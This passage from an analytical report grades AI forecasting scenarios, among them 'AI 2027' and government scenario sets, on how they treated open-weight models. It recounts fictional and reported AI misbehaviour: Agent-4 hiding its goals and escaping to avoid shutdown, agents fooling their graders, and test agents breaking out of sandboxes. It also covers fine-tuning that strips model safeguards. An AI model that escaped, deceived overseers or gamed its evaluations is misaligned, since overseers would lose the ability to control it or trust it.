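- In the early 2030s, companies run entirely by AIs move to countries with fewer rules and accept slightly weaker open models as the price.

None of these is due yet. Laine's forecast about biology is not due either, but people have already disputed its timing. Laine predicts that by 2030 most developers, including Chinese and open-source ones, will limit what their models can do in biology, but that models on the dark web will still design pandemic pathogens for anyone. The difficulty of laboratory work would then be one of the few remaining barriers.

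A commenter who was studying this risk thought the forecast date was too late. The commenter wrote that in March 2025 researchers were already consulting leading models several times a day, and that the models gave outstanding advice on laboratory technique, the skill Laine expected attackers to lack.

Evidence from 2026 also suggests he was wrong about how long safeguards would last. GLM-5.2, which anyone could get from an ordinary website, refused none of SaferAI's dangerous biology tasks. But its answers may still have been poor, so the test does not show that GLM-5.2 could design a pandemic.

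### Before and after each release

| Element | Hobbhahn, December 2022 | Ruby, May 2023 | Clymer, February 2025 | Laine, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether capable open-weight models exist | Stated, right | Stated, right | Silent | Stated, right |
| How near the frontier they are | Silent | Silent | Silent | Stated, partly right |
| Who releases them | Stated, right though vague | Material omission for 2025 | Silent | Stated, partly right |
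| What outsiders do | Stated, partly right | Stated, right | Silent | Stated, partly right |
| Politics and security | Stated, partly right; the pathogen is not yet due | Stated, wrong | Silent | Stated, right on policy; the rest is not yet due |

Mentions of open models did not consistently rise after major releases. Hobbhahn, who wrote before the LLaMA leak, included three episodes about public or stolen weights, while Ruby, who wrote after it, gave them one sentence. After R1, Clymer apparently wrote nothing about open models and Laine wrote a great deal. The raw counts exaggerate these differences because Laine's story is several times as long as Ruby's, and Hobbhahn's is also much longer than Ruby's.

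The later authors had more detail to work with. Hobbhahn's YouTuber uses an unnamed public model. Ruby names LLaMA, and Laine names Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral. Laine could also explain what a company or government gains by giving a model away, which several had shown in practice by 2025.

Open models don't determine the ending of any of the four stories. Without them, Ruby's and Clymer's stories would be almost unchanged. Hobbhahn's would lose its chatbot and pathogen incidents, but the public in his story soon forgets such incidents and AI development carries on as before. Laine's subplots would change, because OpenAI would have less reason to hurry and several governments would keep more control, but robots would still take over most work and humans would still lose control of the economy.

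Publication dates are an imperfect guide to what each author knew. Ruby wrote almost everything in mid-March 2023, about two weeks after the leak, and said a version written six weeks later would probably be different. Clymer may have written most of his story before R1 came out. Laine's two brief mentions of R1 could be late additions to an older draft.

Hobbhahn's story is also a poor example of a text from before open models became prominent, because Stable Diffusion was already four months old when he wrote it. He cites Stable Diffusion as evidence that AI can make good pictures. Right after describing the groups that want to democratize AI, he complains that beautiful images on Twitter drown out the safety community's warnings. He may well have been thinking of the company behind Stable Diffusion, in which case an open release had already influenced him.

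Hobbhahn's own revision comes closest to a direct before-and-after comparison. In early April 2023, a month after LLaMA leaked, he added a note to the post saying he now expected many of the events he had placed in the 2030s to happen before 2030. The note is entirely about speed and doesn't mention LLaMA. Perhaps the leak gave him no reason to change the story, since it already included public models and the theft of a private one.

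Four texts are too few to prove that a release changed how scenarios were written. Clymer and Laine published within weeks of each other, after the same news, yet treated open models completely differently. Their subjects offer a simpler explanation than the timing. Clymer followed one model to a takeover, while Laine followed dozens of competing companies, governments and social movements, and so had far more occasions to ask what each would do with a free model. One reader praised him for avoiding the usual assumption of "one model to rule them all".

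## "AI 2027" (April 2025)

Like Clymer's takeover story, *AI 2027* follows one company whose models improve faster and faster, but it is much longer and dates nearly every step. Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen, Lifland and Romeo Dean published it on 3 April 2025, about ten weeks after DeepSeek released R1.

The company is OpenBrain, a fictional American firm whose competitors start out three to nine months behind. In late 2025 its best public model is Agent-0, and OpenBrain is already using an unreleased successor, Agent-1, to speed up its own research. Each model then does more of the work of building the next. By March 2027 Agent-3 is a better programmer than any human. By September Agent-4 is a better AI researcher than any human, but it has goals of its own and hides them.

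After a whistleblower tells the press, a committee of executives and officials votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story splits into two endings. In the race ending, they keep using it, and AIs kill almost everyone in 2030. In the slowdown ending, they shut it down and build successors that people can control, which leaves a small committee in charge of superintelligent AI.

A Chinese company called DeepCent follows close behind in both endings. Open-weight models get one sentence.

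### One sentence and a miscount

In the entry for early 2026, several rival AIs that the public can use are at least as good as Agent-0, and one of them is "an open-weights model". This competition prompts OpenBrain to release Agent-1. "AI 2027" doesn't give the open model's maker or country, or describe what people do with it, and doesn't mention it again.

At least one critic, Andrew Dickson, missed the scenario's mention of open-weights models. He wrote in *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027"* that the scenario uses the term "open source" exactly once and does not mention open models at all. The April 2025 PDF does use "open source" only once, in the slowdown ending, but it also uses "open-weights" once, which is a more exact name for the models he was looking for. A later post, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*,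 still lists *AI 2027* among the forecasts that omit open models.

"AI 2027" also names several models that anyone could download, including DeepSeek's R1 and V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1. It uses them as examples of training methods, or to show how close China is, and never mentions that the weights are public.

The PDF is the safer text to score because the authors have edited the website. By July 2026 the online copy of *AI 2027* had a new note about the meaning of the date 2027. Its entry for late 2026 also had the Pentagon expanding its contracts with OpenBrain, not beginning them as in the PDF. The open-weights sentence is the same in both.

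Dickson's main complaint still holds after the correction. He wanted "AI 2027" to treat open models as more than a trivial detail, though not as the central plot, and one passing mention hardly does that.

### Did an open model match Agent-0?

Scoring the sentence requires deciding what would count as matching Agent-0. *AI 2027* describes it mainly by its training compute, which is 10^27 operations, or 50 times as many as GPT-4. Training compute is a poor test of ability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year needed fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of them advanced the frontier. An open model could therefore equal the best closed ones with less than a tenth of Agent-0's training compute.

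Benchmark scores don't settle the question either, because "AI 2027" gives none for Agent-0. It did predict that AI agents would reach 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model had reached only 81% by the end of that year. Even the leading closed models may therefore have been less capable than Agent-0 was meant to be.

The fairest substitute is Agent-0's position in the story as the best model the public can use in late 2025. Its real counterparts were Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, both released in November, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December.

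The strongest candidate for the open model is GLM-5, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in February 2026. It scored 50 on Artificial Analysis's composite index, within a point or two of all three closed models. MiniMax's M2.5, another Chinese open-weight model from the same month, scored 80.2% on SWE-bench Verified, against 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5.

These are public tests, which tend to overstate how well open models perform. On private tests the lag was eight to ten months, so with that lag no open model would have equalled Claude Opus 4.5 before July 2026. Epoch AI's general index falls in between, with an average lag of four months. By that measure an open model would equal it in late March, which still just about counts as early 2026.

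Agent-0 may also have come out some time before late 2025, when "AI 2027" describes it as OpenBrain's "latest public model". In a footnote to the release of Agent-1, the authors write that they expect OpenBrain to release models more often than every eight months, but that they left out the smaller releases. If Agent-0 came out eight months before Agent-1, its real counterpart would be a model from the summer of 2025, such as OpenAI's GPT-5. GLM-5 scored higher than GPT-5 on the same index.

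The prediction was therefore right on public tests, but right on private ones only if Agent-0 dates from the summer. In April 2025 it was a modest extrapolation. R1 had recently come within months of OpenAI's o1, and "AI 2027" assumed that open models would stay about that close. The prediction still took some judgment, since Aschenbrenner had predicted the opposite ten months earlier.

The other half of the sentence, in which competition pushes OpenBrain to release Agent-1, also had a precedent. When R1 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring forward some releases. By 2026 the closed companies were releasing models so often that it is hard to attribute any one release to pressure from an open competitor.

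### DeepCent and the real Chinese developers

"AI 2027" uses a fictional company, DeepCent, to avoid singling out a real one. A footnote names DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba as real companies with the kind of strong project that DeepCent represents. All three had published open-weight models by April 2025, but the main story never says that DeepCent does.

In mid-2026 of the scenario, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain's best models, including the unreleased ones. "AI 2027" compares this gap with the one between R1 and o1, in which R1 appeared a month after o1's full release in December 2024. It argues that the true gap was wider, because OpenAI probably had a model as good as R1 for months before it launched o1.

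The six-month estimate was good, falling between the four-month average on Epoch AI's index and the US government's eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4. The lag behind unreleased American models was longer. In early 2026, a reader of the AI Futures Project's grading guessed that companies were releasing their best coding models only about a month after finishing them. If that was right, the lag behind unreleased models was only slightly longer.

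"AI 2027" also gave a plausible reason for the gap. In the scenario, DeepCent does impressive work but is short of chips, and China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power. Moonshot's shortage of computing capacity in July 2026 fits that explanation.

The story is less accurate about the structure of the Chinese industry. It has one leading Chinese company, DeepCent, but in reality DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot all had strong claims to the best open model at different times. This shouldn't count heavily against the scenario, because DeepCent is partly a device to keep the cast small.

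### Why a developer that is behind might publish

In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the story, co-author Dean (2025) wrote that "In China the frontier is open source". He expected leading Chinese companies to spend little on security until 2026, partly because they were publishing their work anyway. He also thought good open models gave American companies less reason to guard their own secrets in 2025.

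Dean argues that a developer six months behind is unlikely to discover anything that would help the leader, so it loses little by publishing, while Chinese companies benefit from learning from each other. China would have a reason to stop publishing once it neared the frontier and its discoveries might help the United States. In the scenario, this happens in 2027, after China steals an American model.

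The forecast held through December 2026. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro even though the model was only about two months behind the American leaders. Alibaba is a partial exception, because it kept some of its larger Max models on its own servers even though they also trailed the leaders, presumably to sell access to them. Dean's account is about rivalry between countries and leaves out this simpler commercial reason to keep a model closed.

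Dean's forecast for the security of Chinese weights was less accurate. He used a scale adapted from RAND, an American research organization, on which a company at level 1 can stop amateurs and a company at level 5 can stop the most capable governments. He put DeepCent at level 0 in December 2024, level 1 a year later and level 3 in December 2026, equal to OpenBrain. At level 3, a company should be able to stop a major criminal group or a disgruntled employee from stealing its best weights within two months. But Moonshot has put weights on a public website, so nobody needs to steal them. Dean expected security to improve because the state would take over Chinese AI research, so this error follows from his larger error in forecasting that takeover.

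None of this earns the story credit for predicting Chinese open releases, because Dean's claims appear only in a companion document.

The omission affects AI 2027's account of 2026. In the story, the Chinese government begins to merge the country's AI companies that summer, with the immediate benefit that they share information. According to a footnote, they share only ideas at first but are also sharing weights by the end of the year. Real Chinese companies were already doing much of this by publishing papers and models, so the government had less to gain from a merger than the story implies, although a merger would also pool the companies' chips.

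### The Chinese merger

In the story, China's leader has long distrusted software companies, but in mid-2026 he commits to a national AI effort. The government builds a protected zone for DeepCent beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Almost half of China's AI computing power goes to a group led by DeepCent. The zone gets over 80% of new chips, rising to more than 90% by the end of the year. The best researchers all join the group over about a year.

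Chinese companies still appeared to be competing at the end of 2026. They launched rival models under their own names, and the government encouraged them to publish. Moonshot would probably not have had to turn away customers in July if it had belonged to a group pooling the country's chips. A smaller secret programme could exist, but redirecting most of the country's new AI chips would be hard to hide from the companies that went without them. The prediction for 2026 is therefore wrong on the public record. "AI 2027" does not predict the full merger until mid-2027.

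The AI Futures Project knew it was being generous to China here. In *Why America Wins*, it forecast that the United States would keep a modest lead in computing power, and listed fast Chinese centralization among its "conservative assumptions". Relaxing that assumption widens the American lead.

This error barely affects the story's estimate of the Chinese lag. DeepCent is already within six months of OpenBrain before the government helps it, so AI 2027 assumes that China needs a merger to catch up, but not to stay that close.

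### The theft of Agent-2

In mid-2026, China's intelligence agencies plan to steal OpenBrain's weights and expect only one chance. Their leaders wonder whether to take Agent-1 immediately or wait for a better model. They wait, and steal Agent-2 in February 2027. Using an insider's access, the thieves copy the model from 25 servers in 100-gigabyte pieces, and the active part of the operation takes less than two hours.

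This prediction is not yet due. Many security specialists thought something similar was likely, though not necessarily so soon. Dean reports that 21 of 27 participants polled at a November 2024 workshop agreed that a state would probably steal a frontier model's weights from an American company before 2030.

The open-weights sentence is relevant to China's decision to wait, although "AI 2027" doesn't make the connection. "AI 2027" measures each model's value by its progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithmic research goes with AI help than without it. Agent-1 gives OpenBrain a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026, and OpenBrain's executives worry that China could get nearly the same benefit by stealing the weights.

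But an open model has just matched Agent-0, between a few months and eight months after its release. If the next one takes as long to match Agent-1, it will be available in the second half of 2026, and DeepCent could download it legally. It might be weaker at AI research than at ordinary tasks, but it would still make stealing Agent-1 much less worthwhile. Agent-2 raises the multiplier to 3, and OpenBrain doesn't release it, so nobody outside can use it or train a copy on its answers. Good open models therefore strengthen the case for waiting to steal Agent-2.

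By December 2026 American companies were accusing Chinese developers of distillation but not of stealing weights. In a policy paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic blamed China's closeness to the frontier on distillation and evasion of the export controls on chips. It argued that acting against both might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrict, so its estimate warrants some caution.

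*AI 2027* includes chip smuggling, which supplies part of DeepCent's computing power. It omits training on the answers of OpenBrain's public models, the method American companies complained about most.

Sentinel, a forecasting group, gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would reach the level of Anthropic's Fable by March 2027, around the time of the fictional theft. It defined that level as a score of 160 on one of Epoch AI's indices. In July 2026, mathematicians were already discussing a result found with Fable. If a Chinese model matched Fable eight months later, that would be consistent with the usual lag and wouldn't require stolen weights. China would also be much further behind than in the scenario, where the theft of Agent-2 gives DeepCent a copy of OpenBrain's best model while OpenBrain is still using it.

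### A model that is safe only on its maker's servers

The passage that depends most on the absence of open models is set in July 2027. OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, a smaller version of Agent-3 that costs a tenth as much to run and is better than a typical OpenBrain employee. A week before the release, outside evaluators test it for dangerous abilities. One fine-tunes it on public data about biological weapons, and it then gives amateurs frighteningly good instructions for designing such a weapon.

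OpenBrain had removed such data from Agent-3's training. According to a footnote, this offers little protection, because anyone who can fine-tune the model can collect the data from the internet and train the model on it. The US government believes that terrorists with the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilization. OpenBrain releases the model anyway, because the model resists attempts to trick it and the weights stay on the company's servers.

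Keeping a model's weights private protects the public, because fine-tuning can cheaply remove the refusals of a model that anyone can download. That protection lasts only until somebody releases the weights of a similarly capable model.

An open equivalent of Agent-3-mini would appear in October 2027, the month of the committee's vote, if the lag were three months, and in May 2028 if it were ten. Neither ending includes such a model, though both continue until 2030. In the race ending, people have stopped worrying about AI-made bioweapons by December 2027 because earlier warnings came to nothing. Agent-5 goes on public sale in 2028, after OpenBrain shows that it would always refuse malicious requests, but this is reassuring only if nobody can get a similar model that doesn't refuse.

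The plot therefore requires open developers to fall further behind, stop publishing their best work, or publish it without terrible results. When Dickson raised the problem, Kokotajlo guessed that a minor lab might release an equivalent of Agent-2 in 2028, a lag of a year or more. He based this guess on how fast he expected progress to be in 2027 and after.

The prediction is not yet due, so it can't count as an error. The early signs are mixed. No open model in December 2026 came close to the abilities the scenario gives Agent-3-mini. But open developers had not fallen further behind, and GLM-5.2, at least, had very weak safeguards.

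### Activists, governments and access after 2027

The story uses "open source" only once, after the vote in the slowdown ending. The President and OpenBrain's chief executive promise to take safety seriously, but the public isn't satisfied. Some people want to shut AI down and others want to go faster, while activists "talk about UBI and open source" (UBI is universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone). AI 2027 doesn't explain what the activists want opened. The prediction is not due until late 2027, and it will be easy to get right because activists were already talking about both in 2025.

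In November 2027 the government closes the advanced AI projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain and sells most of their computing power to it, raising OpenBrain's share of the world total from 20% to 50%. This would stop those companies from training new models, but it would not remove copies of models that anyone had already published. According to a footnote, another 20% of the world's AI computing power remains in the United States, much of it scattered among small clusters or committed to critical uses. Some of the owners could presumably run open models on it, but "AI 2027" doesn't discuss this.

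China's best model is evidently closed by June 2028. American diplomats suspect that DeepCent-2 is hiding its real goals and offer to prove it if they can examine the weights, but Chinese leaders refuse. This fits Dean's view that China would stop publishing when it reached the frontier. If real Chinese companies were still releasing their best models by then, the Americans could download the weights and check.

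AI 2027 comes closest to discussing the politics of independent AI in an appendix on who rules after 2028. It predicts that the public will discover how much power the committee has. One reason, given in a footnote, is that intelligence will be so cheap that people should be able to develop their own powerful AIs and use them to investigate. The committee could prevent this by limiting everyone to AIs that conceal the truth. The limit's success would depend partly on which models people had already downloaded, which AI 2027 doesn't consider either.

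### Verdicts on the five elements

| Element | Claim in the story | Label | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether capable open-weight models exist | One is among the leading public AIs in early 2026 | Stated | Right |
| How near the frontier they are | It matches the best public model of late 2025 | Stated | Right on public tests |
| Who releases them | Nothing on Chinese releases | Silent | Material omission |
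| What outsiders do | They get a cheap model that is easy to fine-tune, from OpenBrain | Stated | Partly right |
| Politics and security | Keeping Agent-3-mini's weights private keeps the public safe in 2027 | Stated | Not yet due |

The top two verdicts in the table come from the same sentence, so they count as one success. "AI 2027" was also right to estimate that DeepCent is six months behind, and wrong to predict a Chinese merger in 2026. The table leaves out both claims because neither is about open models.

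The verdict on fine-tuning is based on the entry for late 2026, in which OpenBrain releases Agent-1-mini. The model costs a tenth as much as Agent-1, is easier to adapt to different uses, and puts OpenBrain far ahead of its competitors. "AI 2027" was right that people would want cheap models they could adapt. But in the story, OpenBrain seems to win this market with no competition from free models, while in reality many developers, including Cursor, started from open weights, mostly Chinese ones.

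### How the authors graded the story

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the story's predictions for 2025. It put progress on the measurable ones at about 65% of the predicted pace and judged most of the others to be on schedule. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a prediction of $18 billion for OpenBrain. The company's valuation was behind, reaching $500 billion in October 2025 instead of the predicted June.

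The open-weights sentence has no grade because it belongs to the first entry after the period the grading covered. The grading method would not have suited it anyway, because the sentence is about the gap between open and closed models, which can stay the same if both improve more slowly than expected. At 65% of the predicted pace, an event the story sets in February 2026, ten months after publication, should take just over 15 months and arrive in July, but GLM-5 came out in February.

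The same method delays the theft of Agent-2 to early 2028 and the release of Agent-3-mini to the autumn of that year. These dates depend on the pace staying steady, and the authors adjusted for slower growth in computing power and staff.

AI 2027 predicted that OpenBrain's competitors would be three to nine months behind. Its authors later corrected this, having found that the leading American companies were within about two months of each other. A reader objected that no company was in the lead, because each was ahead in different areas. The open models of 2026 were about four months behind on Epoch AI's index, which is within the range AI 2027 had predicted for the closed competitors.

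A tracker posted on LessWrong in April 2026 instead divides the scenario into 53 predictions. This works better than a measure of overall pace for the scenario's sentence on open weights, because a grader can check whether an open model had caught up by early 2026 without first deciding how fast everything else moved.

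## Scenarios that made open models part of the plot

Most of the scenarios covered so far would change little if nobody could download a model. The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, gave openness a larger role in the scenarios they wrote for policymakers. An independent writer also published a branch of "AI 2027" in which AIs copy themselves beyond anyone's control.

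Both organisations offered sets of possible futures rather than best guesses, so their work has to be scored differently. A set of five scenarios has five chances to match an event, so a hit in one of them deserves less credit than a hit in Kokotajlo's single story, and a miss counts less against it. But such a set is meant to cover the plausible range, so it is fair to ask whether what happened falls anywhere inside it.

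### How access became an uncertainty

GO-Science, which advises British ministers, drafted its scenarios for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. The UK government outlined them that October in a paper that listed access and ownership among the factors that would shape AI's risks. The full version, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), is dated January 2024 on its cover but went online in April 2025.

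More than 70 experts contributed. The team listed 27 uncertainties and sorted them into five groups: capability, access, safety, use and international cooperation. It then defined two extremes for each group, which gives 32 possible combinations. The team tested the extremes against each other in pairs and removed combinations that seemed incoherent, which left 13. The experts voted on those to choose the final five.

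Access ranged from "controlled" to "open". Under controlled access, big technology companies own most of the models and let people use them through company servers. Under open access, start-ups and open source developers have a larger share, and more models run locally. But GO-Science's definition of open access also included lower investment and lower computing needs, so a company like Moonshot, which trains an enormous model and then gives away the weights, fits neither extreme.

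The experts thought open access was most plausible alongside lower capability. They reasoned that start-ups and open source developers would catch up with the big companies if progress slowed, but that continued progress would probably require more data and chips than anyone else could afford. GO-Science noted that Meta had the money to compete and was releasing its Llama models anyway. Even so, it mostly treated the future of open models as depending on whether a poorly funded community could keep up.

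### Two worlds with open models

Two of the five scenarios have the highest score for open access. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", mainstream progress is steady but gradual until the late 2020s. Then a group of open source developers combines several narrow systems into agents that can plan and carry out long tasks. Some of them had left big labs because they worried about a few companies holding so much power. The agents need less computing power than the labs' models, and the labs take a few weeks to catch up.

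In those weeks, some agents pirate software or take over other people's computers to finish a task, and criminals attack public services. By 2030, intelligence agencies know of terrorist groups using the tools to develop bioweapons. Academics use the same tools to develop vaccines and materials for storing energy. GO-Science asks whether rules for a model's original developer are enough when anyone can adapt the model after release.

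The other scenario, "AI Wild West", has less capable models and many more suppliers. Criminals clone voices and faces for fraud, and the police can't keep up with the number of different systems. Authoritarian states release some of the most advanced models. People in Britain use these models for everyday tasks while governments argue over whether the models are spying tools.

In the three remaining scenarios, companies control access and the trouble comes from other sources, such as unemployment or an AI too general for anyone to test fully. GO-Science left out largely benign futures because it wanted to give officials problems to solve. It also assumed that the UK government would do nothing new. These choices explain some of the disorder in the open scenarios, though the experts also judged open access to be less safe.

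### The turning points for 2025

Each scenario lists events in 2025 that could lead to it, and these can now be checked. The closest match to what happened is in "AI Wild West", where companies from authoritarian states start selling AI worldwide. Their products are cheap and advanced enough to attract some British users, though many others stay cautious. DeepSeek's app topped download charts in several countries in January 2025, and several governments soon barred officials from using it. GO-Science had drafted the scenarios before DeepSeek released its first model.

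This prediction is a clear hit, with two reservations. It is about products and does not mention downloadable weights. GO-Science also expected authoritarian states to make their breakthroughs with data from domestic services and surveillance, whereas DeepSeek relied heavily on published research and its own engineering.

In the same scenario, criminals sell phishing and identity theft add-ons for open source language models. This prediction was also right, but it was easy to make, because in July 2023 the security company SlashNext had already described WormGPT, a criminal chatbot whose seller said it was based on GPT-J. In June 2025 another security company, Cato Networks, found two newer chatbots using the WormGPT name. One used Mistral's open-weight Mixtral, but the other used xAI's closed model Grok, so criminals did not depend on open weights.

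In GO-Science's scenario "Unpredictable Advanced AI", a conflict disrupts supplies from a major chipmaker, only the big labs can afford the remaining chips, and open source researchers turn to systems that need less computing power. No such conflict happened in 2025. But scarce chips did encourage efficiency in China, where DeepSeek trained its V3 model on chips that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with American export rules. GO-Science was partly right about the pressure to use less computing power, but wrong about its cause and about who would respond, since DeepSeek was a well-funded company rather than a loose group of researchers.

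### "Plateau" and its two endings

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), published for the Centre for Future Generations on 10 July 2025, presents five scenarios, each with two endings. The team consulted experts and, like GO-Science, worked out which combinations of uncertainties made sense together. The scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI improves and how concentrated its development is.

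The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, the web version of the study, says the scenarios were chosen partly to provoke discussion. The centre's page about its method contrasts such sets of scenarios with Kokotajlo's 2021 story, which follows a single path.

"Plateau" combines slow progress with many developers. Companies run out of good training data, and AI agents learn to fool the software that grades them. Investors lose interest in ever-larger data centres. Europe takes the opportunity to invest, and one European company almost matches the American and Chinese leaders by the end of 2025. By late 2026 progress has slowed further, but small models are good enough to run on phones and laptops. Some companies release the weights of older or smaller models, and volunteers adapt them to local languages and needs.

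Most of this had failed by December 2026. American companies were spending about $700 billion that year on data centres and chips. France's Mistral, the obvious European candidate, released the open-weight model Mistral Large 3 in December 2025, but it was well behind the leaders.

Progress did not plateau either. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), an update of the British scenarios, cites tests by the evaluation group METR that measure the length of software tasks AI can complete about half the time. That length rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months.

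"Plateau" was right that many people would run small models on their own computers and that developers in many countries would adapt them. The volunteers' shared training runs had a precedent in INTELLECT-2, which the American start-up Prime Intellect released in May 2025. The company made it by further training one of Alibaba's open models on computers contributed from around the world.

The companies in "Plateau" keep their newest large models to themselves. Some real companies did the same, including OpenAI, whose open gpt-oss models were weaker than its closed ones. But by July 2025, six months after DeepSeek's R1, several Chinese developers were releasing their best models.

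Both endings are set in 2027 or later, so neither can be scored yet. In "A Bright Winter", a last huge training run disappoints and investors pull out, but free alternatives keep AI cheap and people have time to adapt. Few other scenarios have capable open models in wide use while life stays fairly calm.

"Decentralised Mayhem" begins with the same training run, but this time it succeeds. Rival companies hire away the developer's researchers and learn its methods. Four months later OmniAI, a fictional American company, releases an open-weight model that is almost as good. OmniAI has tried to build safeguards that fine-tuning can't remove, but outsiders break them by December 2027, and hackers use the altered copies to attack small companies and local governments.

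The four-month delay equals the average lag on Epoch AI's general index in 2026. The safeguards' failure is also plausible. In 2024 Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a way to train open models to resist harmful fine-tuning, and later that year Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that small changes to an attack could often defeat such protections.

In response to the attacks, the United States, the European Union and China ban the publication of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Such a limit might not achieve much, because according to Kaplan, some of the leading Claude models of 2026 stayed below it. An open-weight developer with equally efficient methods could legally publish a leading model.

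### How "Big AI" gets rid of open models

Another of the Centre's scenarios, "Big AI", has faster progress and very few developers. By mid-2027, three American companies hold about 85% of the world market for advanced AI. In one ending, they threaten to withdraw their services from Europe, and the EU weakens its rules because European businesses have no good alternative.

Good open models would make that threat much weaker, because the businesses could switch to them. Özcan and colleagues addressed this problem explicitly by assuming that liability concerns and investor pressure would lead to strict limits on advanced open models in the United States, and that a chip shortage would hold China back. Kokotajlo left it unexplained in his 2021 story.

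Neither assumption had come true by December 2026. The US government was encouraging open releases, though in the scenario it doesn't turn against them until 2027. The scenario also has Chinese companies losing momentum by late 2025 and unable to meet their customers' demand. Chinese developers did face a shortage, as Moonshot's lack of capacity in July 2026 showed, but they did not lose momentum, and by then they had most of the leading open models.

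These are the verdicts on the claims now due:

| Scenario | Claim | Date in the scenario | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI Wild West" | Cheap, advanced AI from authoritarian states sells worldwide | 2025 | Right |
| "AI Wild West" | Criminals sell phishing tools for open models | 2025 | Right, but easy |
| "Unpredictable Advanced AI" | A chip shortage pushes open developers towards lighter models | 2025 | Partly right |
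| "Plateau" | A European company almost matches the leaders | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| "Plateau" | Progress slows as investment dries up | Late 2026 | Wrong |
| "Plateau" | Small models run locally and communities adapt them | Late 2026 | Right |
| "Plateau" | The models that companies open are older or smaller | Late 2026 | Partly right |
| "Big AI" | A chip shortage costs Chinese developers their momentum | Late 2025 | Partly right |

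### AIs that copy themselves

Alvin Anestrand's "Rogue Replication Timeline" (2025) follows *AI 2027* until mid-2026. Around then, AIs that nobody controls start copying themselves across cloud computers. In October 2027, OpenBrain's Agent-4 discovers that the company plans to shut it down in favour of a safer model, and it escapes.

Anestrand was not on the team behind the original. He backed his version with forecasts of when AIs would be able to replicate and when they would start, so it is closer to a prediction than the planners' scenarios are. In a related post, *What if Agent-4 breaks out*, he compared several stories about escaped AIs and said he wasn't trying to determine which was most plausible, a caveat that applies to the comparison and not to his own timeline.

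An AI can copy itself only if it, or someone helping it, has its weights. Published weights are the easiest to get, but someone could steal a closed model's weights, or the model could copy them out itself. Uncontrolled copying therefore doesn't imply open releases, so this report doesn't score the premise as a prediction about openness. Open weights would still make the copying harder to stop, because a developer can't delete other people's copies.

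By December 2026, events had come only partway towards this scenario. According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Those agents belonged to the companies testing them. Escaping a test environment is also much easier than finding computers to run on and multiplying for months without being shut down. The scenario's date of mid-2026 therefore looks too early, although a few such copies might escape notice.

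### Slow progress or disorder?

GO-Science scored all its scenarios from 1 to 5, both in the original set and in the June 2026 update, so readers can check what it paired with openness. In the table, a high safety score means a safer world. The openness score also reflects factors such as price and the number of competing developers.

| Scenario | Set | Capability | Openness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
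| "Unpredictable Advanced AI" | 2023 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| "AI Wild West" | 2023 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| "AI Disrupts the Workforce" | 2023 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" | 2023 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| "AI Disappoints" | 2023 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| "Open Frontier" | 2026 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| "Slow Burn" | 2026 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| "Augmented Growth" | 2026 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| "Transformation Economy" | 2026 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| "Take-Off" | 2026 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

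In the original set, openness is associated with disorder. The two open scenarios average 1.5 for safety, while the other three average 4.3. The open scenarios average 4 for capability, slightly more than the others, even though the experts associated openness with slow progress.

In the update, openness is associated with slowing progress instead. The two scenarios in which progress slows average 4 for openness, and the other three average 2. Openness is less strongly linked to danger, because the least safe scenario is now "Take-Off", where the US government and leading American companies control the best models.

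"Open Frontier" is the most open scenario in the update. War and trade restrictions limit the supply of chips after 2028, businesses turn to cheaper open models, and most of the world outside the United States and Europe runs on Chinese systems. Criminals and governments launch frequent cyberattacks, and some AIs escape their operators. GO-Science based this scenario on "AI Wild West" but lowered its capability score from 3 to 1.

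It also dropped "Unpredictable Advanced AI", the only scenario in either set with top scores for both capability and openness. GO-Science merged it with "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" to form "Take-Off", explaining that the two overlapped. The merged scenario keeps the danger, but its main developers have stopped releasing open weights.

The timing was odd, because GO-Science put the lag of open models at around three months in an annex to the update and said that the gap had shortened despite rapid progress. It considered three months important in a race between developers but "almost nothing" for the spread of AI through society. Yet in "Transformation Economy", where progress continues at roughly its current rate, open models are about 18 months behind.

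The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios also have open models thriving when progress is slow, in "Plateau", and restricted when closed models improve quickly, in "Big AI". Here too, the organisation's analysis differs from its scenarios. *Beyond the binary*, its report on open-weight models, describes them as rapidly closing the gap with closed ones.

It makes sense to connect openness with slow progress, because the same lag in months is a smaller gap in ability when the frontier is moving slowly. If open developers stay three months behind while progress falls to half its speed, the gap in ability also halves. But fast progress leaves them more months behind only if something stops them from keeping up, such as a lack of money, chips or knowledge. By 2026 several Chinese companies had enough of all three to stay close.

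The link between open models and disorder is harder to judge because the worst events in these scenarios happen between late 2027 and 2030. People have done serious harm with open models, especially image generators, but the documented cases are much less severe than the attacks on infrastructure that the scenarios describe.

Three of the scenarios come near the real combination of a fast-moving frontier with open models close behind:

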